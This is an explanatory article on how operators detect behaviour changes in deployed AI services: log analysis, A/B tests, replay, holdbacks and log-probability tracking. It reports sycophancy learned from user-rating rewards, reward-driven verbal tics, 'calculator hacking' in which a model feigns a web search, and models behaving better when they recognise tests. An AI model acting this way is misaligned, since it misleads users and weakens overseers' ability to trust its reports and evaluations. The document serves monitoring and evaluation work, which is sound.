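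In a later exchange with another user, Cherny gave some evidence that adaptive thinking was at fault. Telemetry confirmed that all of this user's requests were set to high effort. But Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off for the time being. The user did so but soon reported similar failures. The evidence came from only a handful of transcripts, and Anthropic's April 23 report does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

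Cherny's objection does not apply to the fall in files read per edit either, because the logs record tool calls whether or not they show the reasoning. But the team's work was changing too, and a fall from 21.8 to 6.3, 5.2 and 2.8 would also be expected in a project that moves from studying existing code to writing new code. The published percentages imply that the good period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 14,000 in each of the next two periods. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so the baseline could not be extended.

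The later part of the decline is even harder to interpret. In early March the team went from at most three simultaneous sessions on two subsystems to ten or more across ten projects, and logged requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, copies of the program that a session starts to do research or review code. If the count left out the files that subagents read, some of the reading had moved to where it wasn't counted, much as processor time moves between functions at Meta. Comparing the same kind of task in the same project before and after mid-February would be more informative than adding another hundred thousand tool calls to the data.

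The claims about time of day are the weakest. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that users suspected Anthropic of rationing computing power, which the company denied. Vanik found that the longest hourly median signature was 8.8 times the shortest after Anthropic hid the reasoning, but only 2.6 times the shortest before, and took this as a sign of rationing. The longest median came from 1 a.m., which had only 13 reasoning blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50, the ratio is 2.6 again. This is a small example of the problem of many slices, since the hours with the least data, out of 24, will usually have the most extreme medians.

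### When the logging changes

The analysis contains a second possible logging error. Vanik wrote a script that stops Claude from quitting early when its answer contains phrases such as "good stopping point". The script caught 173 such cases in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. But Vanik added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the script probably did not exist, or did not yet contain those phrases, while Claude was working well. If so, the zero count before March 8 is not evidence that Claude behaved differently then. The totals also need checking, since the daily counts add up to 176 and the categories to 149. Running the finished list of phrases over all the stored answers would give a fair comparison.

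An operator can make the same mistakes on a larger scale by changing a refusal classifier, storing only part of each answer or adding a field halfway through the month. The operator can help prevent them by storing missing values as missing instead of zero, and by recording the versions of the logging software and every classifier with each entry. When replacing a classifier, the operator can measure the effect directly by running the old and new ones on the same answers for a week.

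Anthropic's gradual rollout of hidden reasoning made it possible to test the setting's effect. On March 8, about 42% of the team's reasoning blocks still had visible text. If the setting reduced reasoning, that day's sessions with hidden text should have had shorter signatures and fewer files read per edit than the sessions with visible text. If it changed only the display, the two groups should have been similar on both measures, provided that they involved similar work.

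## Sycophancy and goblins in ChatGPT: changes nobody had planned to measure

Anthropic's tests missed the faults in Claude partly because the results were noisy. OpenAI's tests of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, had clearer results, which were mostly favourable. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25 but began to withdraw it on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

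OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The table shows how the model did in the checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
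| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | | Not part of the release process |

An A/B test gives the new model to some users while the rest keep the old one. If the operator assigns users at random, a difference between the groups must come from the model. OpenAI's test in April detected a real change in behaviour, but all its measures depended on whether people liked the model, so OpenAI mistook the change for an improvement.

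The offline tests could easily have missed the change too. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to make it more or less sycophantic. Every version answered 53% or 54% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with 82% correct answers, the version with no special instructions with 60%, and the most sycophantic version with 9%.

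Accounts differ on how much OpenAI's staff had noticed. OpenAI reports that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, although some testers worried about the model's tone and style. But the team responsible for tone did call the model sycophantic, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. The investigation also found that this version had won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. In both accounts, management preferred the favourable numbers to the testers' judgement.

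The testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not report how often they doubted updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody outside the company can estimate their false-alarm rate. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such judgements even when the A/B test looks good, which will presumably delay some harmless updates.

### Ratings when users like the fault

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training the update. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A model trained to get good ratings will probably also get them in an A/B test, so the test result was weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

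Ratings are a poor measure of quality even without this problem. *UXBench* (2026) examined 400,000 randomly chosen turns of conversation with AI assistants and found likes and dislikes extremely sparse. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) shows why the few ratings that do arrive are hard to interpret. Let q be the share of answers that are good, r the probability that a user rates a good answer, and κ the factor by which a user is more likely to rate a bad one. Then

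thumbs-up rate = q × r,

thumbs-down rate = (1 − q) × κ × r.

The operator observes two rates but has three unknowns. Suppose 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. These rates fit a service where 30% of answers are good and users rate good and bad answers about equally often (r = 17%, κ = 0.86). They fit equally well if 70% are good and users are nearly five times as likely to rate a bad answer (r = 7%, κ = 4.7). The paper's remedy is to add prior assumptions about how users respond.

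Those assumptions can fail when the users change. If a product launch brought in people half as likely to rate bad answers, the thumbs-down rate would halve even if quality stayed the same. Ratings also depend on the type of task. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of production chatbots, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Average approval therefore changes with the mix of users, as the overall refusal rate does.

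The equations also assume that users give good answers a thumbs-up and bad ones a thumbs-down. Sycophancy breaks this assumption, because a user who likes a flattering but wrong answer may well give it a thumbs-up. Correcting for which users leave ratings cannot fix this. *UXBench* supplements the ratings with signs of dissatisfaction, such as complaints and rephrased questions, but a flattered user has little reason to complain or rephrase.

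Experiments mostly confirm that users like some sycophancy. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. In one of Naveed and Fain's studies, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, people who used the version told to put accuracy first were 0.64 points less satisfied than people who used the version with no special instructions. The openly sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the version with no special instructions.

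If an update changed a model from the most accurate of these versions to the most sycophantic, its accuracy under pressure would fall from 82% to 9% and its ratings would rise. This comparison is rough because the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not only its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the fact that it disagreed.

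Heavy flattery may still lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), quality ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once the answers became openly sycophantic. If that holds for real traffic, a slightly too critical model and a far too flattering one could get the same average rating.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found in chat logs that users tend to praise a model for not refusing improper requests. A fault that stopped a model from refusing dangerous requests could therefore raise users' approval of it.

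Ratings do seem to fall when users notice harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average where there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret. It was above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

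The proportion of potentially harmful conversations in this data rose during the year. Sharma and colleagues found that high-risk topics had become more common, but the rates within those topics had risen too, so the change in topics did not fully explain the rise. The people giving ratings may also have changed. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about simple failures and 50 are potentially harmful. If a better model halves those complaints, 700 rated conversations remain, and the potentially harmful share rises from 5% to 7.1% even though the number of such conversations stays the same. This could happen within every topic, so splitting the data by topic cannot rule it out.

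An operator can still use ratings to detect a change if the monitor looks for rises as well as falls, as a two-sided CUSUM does. To find out why approval rose, the operator then has to read answers or measure something other than approval. Return visits are not independent enough of approval for this. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the withdrawal, still treats them as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but people may also return to a model because it flatters them.

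### Measuring sycophancy afterwards

OpenAI then added the missing sycophancy test, which scored answers to a fixed set of messages. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. It is encouraging that the two methods agree, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that grader recognises.

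A single score can also miss a large change in a related behaviour. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions both validated the user in 94.3% of answers. But when the researchers presented each side of the same personal conflict separately, the milder version told both sides they were in the right in 41% of cases, and the stronger version did so in 63%.

The overall rate of sycophancy also depends on the mix of users. In a 2026 report quoted on Willison's blog, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both unusually high rates. As with refusals, an operator therefore has to break the rate down by topic before attributing a rise to the model.

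### Goblins in ChatGPT

The next unplanned change was harmless, which makes it easier to study. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found out. Users had complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

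A grader that scores answers one at a time would probably never have caught this, because one "little goblin" does no harm to an answer, and the problem was how often the word appeared. OpenAI could measure the rise afterwards only because it still had text from before the launch. An operator who had stored only token counts and grades would have had no baseline for a word nobody had thought to count.

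The 175% figure alone was not enough to conclude that the model had changed. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that the GPT-5.1 update also added five options to ChatGPT's personality menu. New options can lead users to switch settings in the same week that the model changes. At the time, OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

Goblin mentions increased even more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI split the traffic by personality. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI argues that if the mentions had come from a fashion spreading across the internet, they would have been distributed more evenly across personalities.

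That is a good reason to look at Nerdy, but it does not prove that the setting was the cause, since people who choose it may talk about fantasy games more than others do. OpenAI's examination of the training data is stronger evidence because it does not depend on who chose the setting. The company compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

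OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward made the words more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI reused some of those answers as examples for further training, which taught the model to use the words in other contexts.

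OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Low counts in Codex after that would show that the instruction worked, but the model's underlying tendency to mention the creatures might not have weakened.

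### More goblins without a change in the model

OpenAI's two percentages are enough to calculate how much a change in users could have contributed. Nerdy responses had 66.7/2.5 = 26.7 times the average number of goblin mentions, and all other responses had 33.3/97.5 = 0.34 times the average. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses, on average.

Suppose Nerdy's share of responses had doubled from 2.5% to 5% while the model stayed the same. For every 100 original mentions, there would then have been 133.4 from Nerdy and 33.3 × 95/97.5 = 32.4 from the other settings, whose share would have fallen from 97.5% to 95%. The total would have been 165.8, a rise of about 66%.

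The table compares this with other possible changes. OpenAI has not given the absolute frequency, so the rates are based on an invented starting point of 100 mentions per 100,000 responses. The standardised rate keeps Nerdy's share at 2.5%.

| Case | Nerdy's share | Rate in Nerdy | Rate elsewhere | Overall rate | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.5% | 2,668 | 34 | 100 | 100 |
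| Nerdy's share doubles | 5% | 2,668 | 34 | 166 | 100 |
| Both rates rise by 66% | 2.5% | 4,429 | 57 | 166 | 166 |
| Operator removes Nerdy | 0% | none | 34 | 34 | undefined |
| Operator removes Nerdy, rate elsewhere doubles | 0% | none | 68 | 68 | undefined |

The overall rate is the same in the second and third rows, but the rates within each personality differ. Nerdy's share of all goblin mentions would be misleading, because it rises from 67% to 80% when more people choose Nerdy but stays at 67% when the habit grows by the same proportion in every personality, as it did during training.

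The same calculation casts some doubt on the first warning in November. If the 78-fold difference already existed then, growth in Nerdy's share from 1% to 5% would alone have raised total mentions by 175%. Later evidence from training makes it very likely that the model did change, but OpenAI has published no breakdown by personality for November, so it is unknown how much the users contributed to that first rise.

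Removing a setting creates the opposite problem. In the last row, the overall rate is a third lower than at the start, although every remaining user sees twice as many goblins. The standardised rate cannot be calculated because Nerdy no longer has a rate. The operator has to compare the remaining settings' rates before and after the removal. OpenAI did something close to this when it noted that GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 even without Nerdy.

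### Choosing what to count

OpenAI has added measures after each surprise. In October 2025, it created new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. This prevents known faults from recurring, but the next fault may be a different one. In early 2025, nobody would have thought to measure both goblins and GPT-5.3 Instant's habit of ending answers with teasers such as "You'll never believe…". TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* reports that OpenAI reduced the teasers in an update after release.

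An operator could instead count every word. With 50,000 words and three-sigma limits, chance alone would raise about 135 false alarms a week. Stricter limits can reduce these, as with the thousand slices of Claude's traffic, and a service as large as ChatGPT has enough data to use them. The larger problem is that many words really do become more common when users start discussing a new film, an election or Halloween.

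Having the old and new models answer the same conversations would remove most of these changes. OpenAI used this method for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the final answer with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared how often each model's simulated answers broke OpenAI's content rules. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Because both models answered the same conversations, the change in users between releases could not have caused either difference.

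The method cannot show how people will use the new model, and OpenAI measured only a fixed list of forbidden categories. It tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests. If ten independent categories had not changed, the tests would still produce at least one false alarm 65% of the time.

However, an operator could search the paired answers much more broadly by comparing the frequency of every word or phrase in the two sets and examining the largest differences. This would probably have found the goblins before release, if the sample included enough conversations with the Nerdy setting. It would also find hundreds of real differences that nobody minds, because a new model is supposed to write differently. Some newer monitors derive their measures from the data, but someone still has to decide which differences are faults. For the GPT-4o update,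 such a search might well have found more praise and fewer objections, but OpenAI would have had to recognise that as a problem while the users in its A/B test were rating the model well.

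## Fixed test prompts for detecting changes in AI services

An operator can remove the effect of changing users by sending the model the same test prompts every day. This keeps the shares w_k constant, so a lasting change in the results must come from the model or the systems that run it. The method requires no access to logs, and much of the research on it comes from people checking services they did not run.

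### ChatGPT and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to tell whether a number is prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8% (Fortune, 2023). Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had become worse, and some took the study as proof.

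Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would get full marks by always answering "prime" and none by always answering "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that the model's default answer had changed and that the study contained no evidence of lost ability.

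In a revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. On this larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Readers can use their breakdown of GPT-4's answers to calculate what its accuracy would have been with other mixtures of primes and composites.

| Share of primes in the test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
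| 50% (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 11% (as among all whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000) | 73.4% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 70.4% | 99.8% |

GPT-4 would have seemed to improve if it had been tested on randomly chosen whole numbers. The score on a fixed set of prompts is a standardised rate, and whoever writes the prompts chooses the reference shares, perhaps without noticing.

A difference in the composites tested may explain why the March model's 70.4% on composites seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding. Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites, with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit was even or a 5 would have scored about 84% on the revised test, almost exactly GPT-4's result in March. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used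 that shortcut, but the shortcut would explain both findings.

Nobody disputed that GPT-4 had changed. Between March and June, the average length of its answers to the prime questions fell from 638 characters to 4, and the share of 100 sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%. The questions were the same in both months, so new users cannot explain these differences. It is harder to tell whether a change is for the worse. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started adding text around its code, which can stop even a correct program from running.

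The two versions also had different dates in OpenAI's catalogue, so customers didn't need statistics to know that they differed. Catching an unannounced change requires frequent checks, which soon become expensive. One project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost to a few cents a year by tracking log-probabilities. Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. A token with a probability of 50% has a log-probability of −0.69, and a token with 1% has −4.61. Log-probabilities also show how probable the tokens the model didn't pick were, so they can reveal a change that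 leaves the answer the same.

The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests because the server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Other users therefore still have a small influence on the result.

To average out this noise, the method collects N responses in each of two periods. If ā_i(1) and ā_i(2) are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of different tokens, the test statistic is

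S = (1/n) × Σ_i |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|.

For example, if three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.70, −1.20 and −2.50 in one period and −0.65, −1.30 and −2.56 in the next, the differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.06, and S is 0.07. A permutation test shuffles the responses between the two periods to check whether 0.07 is more than chance would produce. When a token is missing from a response's list, the method gives it the lowest log-probability on that list.

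To compare this method with others, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. They trained some copies further on 1 to 512 conversations, and deleted weights from others or added noise to their weights. The AUC below is the probability that a method gives a higher score when comparing the original with an altered copy than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing would give 0.5.

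| Method | Sent each hour | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing, which compares the text of answers | 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions overall, but it is more than two thousand times cheaper. It was also much better at detecting the smallest deletions, and still worked well when about one weight in a thousand was missing, while the algebra questions needed one in sixteen. The price covers one round an hour, and each comparison in the benchmark used ten rounds from each side, so an operator who paid this little would need ten hours after a change to collect as much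 data.

### An alarm limit of twelve standard deviations

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour they computed S by comparing the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the mean of a running window of 100 values.

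An upper limit of 12 standard deviations is very high by textbook standards. The endpoints' tracking times add up to 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly checks. If S were normally distributed, a limit of 3 standard deviations would produce about 500 false alarms in that time, and a limit of 4.6 would produce fewer than one on average.

But S is far from the textbook case, because successive values share nearly all their data. A hundred hourly values draw on about six days of responses, enough for only three non-overlapping comparisons. Their standard deviation is a poor estimate of how much S varies over several months, and after a quiet week it may be much too small. The noise also changes with server load.

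A change can also raise the limit used to detect it. After the change, S rises for 24 hours as new responses fill the later window, and these higher values increase the running standard deviation, which raises the limit. If the change is large and sudden, S can pass the limit before it has risen much, but during a gradual rollout S might never pass it, for the same reason that a moving average can miss a slow rise in refusals.

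The floor of 1.0 matters at least as much as the 12. It requires the log-probabilities to move by 1.0 on average, so a typical token's probability must rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7. In the benchmark, the method could often detect a single step of further training, but a change that small would probably stay well below the floor, and this monitor would have missed it. The researchers had no list of true changes to tune their limits against, but an operator could use its own release records to choose a lower floor.

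The monitor found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host can change the numerical precision of such a model or the software that runs it, so these models may be less stable than customers might expect. Open-weight models also made up most of the sample. But if the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure all served closed models, each open-weight endpoint had about one suspected change a year on average, roughly four times the rate for closed ones. The monitor detected no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

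No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers had written to several providers about changes they suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably trivial, because the tokens at the provider Chutes changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

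*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, which sends 800 short requests from a fixed set, converts the answers into vectors and compares them with an earlier batch. When it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Users may not have noticed any difference. In controlled tests, the system caught a new model version or lower numerical precision at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature, the setting for randomness, from 0.7 to 0.6. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 raised an alarm, so "no change since the last check" is not a useful null hypothesis for an endpoint like that.

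### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter return log-probabilities. Providers can also make tracking harder at any time. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without log-probabilities. They use prompts for which the model's two leading tokens are almost exactly tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by d, then at temperature T it picks the leading one with probability

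p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

When two tokens are exactly tied, the difference between their logits, d, is 0, and the probability of choosing the first, p, is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update moves d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take a great many requests. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 99.995%, and a handful of requests is enough. An ordinary prompt with d = 2 would be useless at that temperature, since the model would give the same token before and after the update.

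Such ties are easy to find, partly because computers round the scores. The method sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers differ. It sends five of these prompts 50 times each to build a reference, then three times each at every check. The distance between the two sets of answers is half the sum of the absolute differences in the tokens' frequencies. If a change breaks a 50/50 tie so that the model always returns one of the tokens, the distance is 0.5.

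When a prompt normally splits 50/50 between two answers, three responses to it will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. All five prompts will therefore appear to have changed in about one check in a thousand. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, about 1,200 checks in total, so they could expect roughly one such coincidence. They counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

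The method found eight changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. In tests on altered copies of nine open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only the text reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

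The method does not work on every endpoint. A search of 131 endpoints found tied prompts on at most 78%. The ties are also specific to each model, so after a real change the search may have to start again.

### Replaying logged conversations

Operators have their users' requests, which are better test prompts than the letter "x". Operators can replay these logged requests through the old and new models, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

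Comparing the two models' answers request by request makes the measured difference much more precise. Suppose the invented AI service replays 100,000 requests, and the old model refuses 1,600 of them and the new one 1,950. If the models had answered separate samples of users, the difference of 350 would be about 6 standard errors. When both models answer the same requests, only the requests on which they disagree add noise. If the new model refuses 400 requests that the old one answered, and answers 50 that the old one refused, the standard error is √(400 + 50), or about 21 requests, and the difference is more than 16 standard errors.

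In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well replay forecasts a released model's behaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases and used a grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replayed answers. After release, they ran the same grader on live traffic.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The size of the change was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

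The study also separates the effect of changed users from the effect of an imperfect replay. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate is the product of two others:

forecast / actual = (A / B) × (B / actual),

where A is GPT-5.4's rate when it answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, and B is its rate when it answers replayed conversations from its own time in service. A/B differs from 1 only because people's conversations changed. B/actual differs from 1 because the replay system does not behave quite like the live one.

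The worst errors came from the replay system. The largest was a factor of 21, for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and live traffic had 35.2. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator who compared replayed answers from a new model with logged answers from an old one could easily mistake a replay error for a difference between the models. Using replayed answers for both models removes the error to the extent that it affects both equally.

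Comparing live logs from before and after a release would also have been risky, because Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes to the system prompt rather than changes in the users.

Another advantage of real conversations over test questions is that models rarely mistake them for tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so a monitor that relies on test prompts could miss faults.

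However, replay covers only one answer. The earlier turns come from the old model, and the user cannot react to what the new one writes. Agents are even harder to replay, because their next step depends on files and websites that have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original run, the code and a database of past tool responses.

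### Keeping some users on the old model

Unlike fixed prompts, live users react to the model, so an operator may also want to keep a random share of them on the old version after a release, which engineers call a holdback. A canary test does the reverse and gives a few users the new version first. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing the two groups at the same time, because comparing Monday's new version with Sunday's old one would mostly measure the difference between weekday and weekend use.

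Random assignment gives both groups the same expected user mix. The difference between their refusal rates is therefore, on average,

R_new(t) − R_old(t) = Σ_k w_k(t) × (p_k,new − p_k,old).

If the models respond the same way to each kind of request, every term is zero, whatever the shares are that day. The operator therefore needs no classifier or seasonal baseline, and does not have to know which kinds of users exist. If a product launch brings in students, they arrive in both groups. The mix still affects the size of a real difference between the models. The faulty update, which raised refusals of work requests by half a percentage point, would open a gap of 0.35 points on weekdays and 0.20 at weekends.

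Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, illustrate the idea with an example from the statistician Abraham Wald, who wanted to compare two guns in gusty wind. If both fire at the same moment, the wind affects them equally, and it is enough to count the hits. Applied to refusals, the method asks which model the next refusal will come from. If a share h of requests goes to the old model, and the new model refuses q times as often, the probability that the next refusal comes from the old one is

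h / (h + (1 − h) × q).

Anything that multiplies both models' refusal rates by the same factor, such as a busy Saturday, drops out of the formula.

With a 10% holdback, the old model should produce 10% of refusals if the update changes nothing. On the first weekday of the faulty update, it would produce 160 of 1,915 refusals, or 8.4%. That is about 2.4 standard errors from 10%, and four weekdays of data would raise the difference to 4.8. The standardised rate showed the same fault at 9 standard errors on the first day, but it relied on a known baseline and correctly labelled groups. Splitting users equally between the two models would give about 4 standard errors from one day's data, but would keep half of them on a model the operator wants to replace.

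Few engineers will wait four days before looking at the data. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report that developers at Netflix repeated tests whose guarantees hold only if they are run once, so every extra look raised the chance of a false alarm. Lindon and Malek's test instead updates the odds that the split of events has changed. An operator who acts only when the odds reach 20 to 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check.

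The operator should assign each user, rather than each request, to one of the two models. Otherwise one model's answer can shape the next question that the other model receives, so the two groups are not independent. Even with assignment by user, the groups can come to differ. If a faulty update drives away people who use the service for work, the new model is left with a larger share of leisure requests. Counting the users who remain in each group helps to reveal this.

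A holdback cannot detect a fault that affects both groups equally. If the two models share a router, and the router misdirects requests as Anthropic's did in 2025, both failure rates rise and the gap between them may stay at zero. Google therefore advises checking absolute levels as well, which again requires a baseline to compare them with.

An operator may also be unable to keep the old version in use. A company that builds on another firm's model loses the old version when the provider withdraws it, and in 2023 OpenAI maintained its dated snapshots for only a few months. An operator that replaces a model because it is dangerous cannot reasonably leave a tenth of its users on the old one. Running two versions also takes extra hardware and staff time.

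According to *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, most long-term holdbacks end without anyone learning anything, and operators should start one only to answer a clear question. Detecting slow decline is a good reason to run one. If each of ten releases raises refusals by 3%, no single comparison with the previous release may stand out, but comparing the newest model with a group still on the first would show a rise of 34%.

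### What fixed prompts miss

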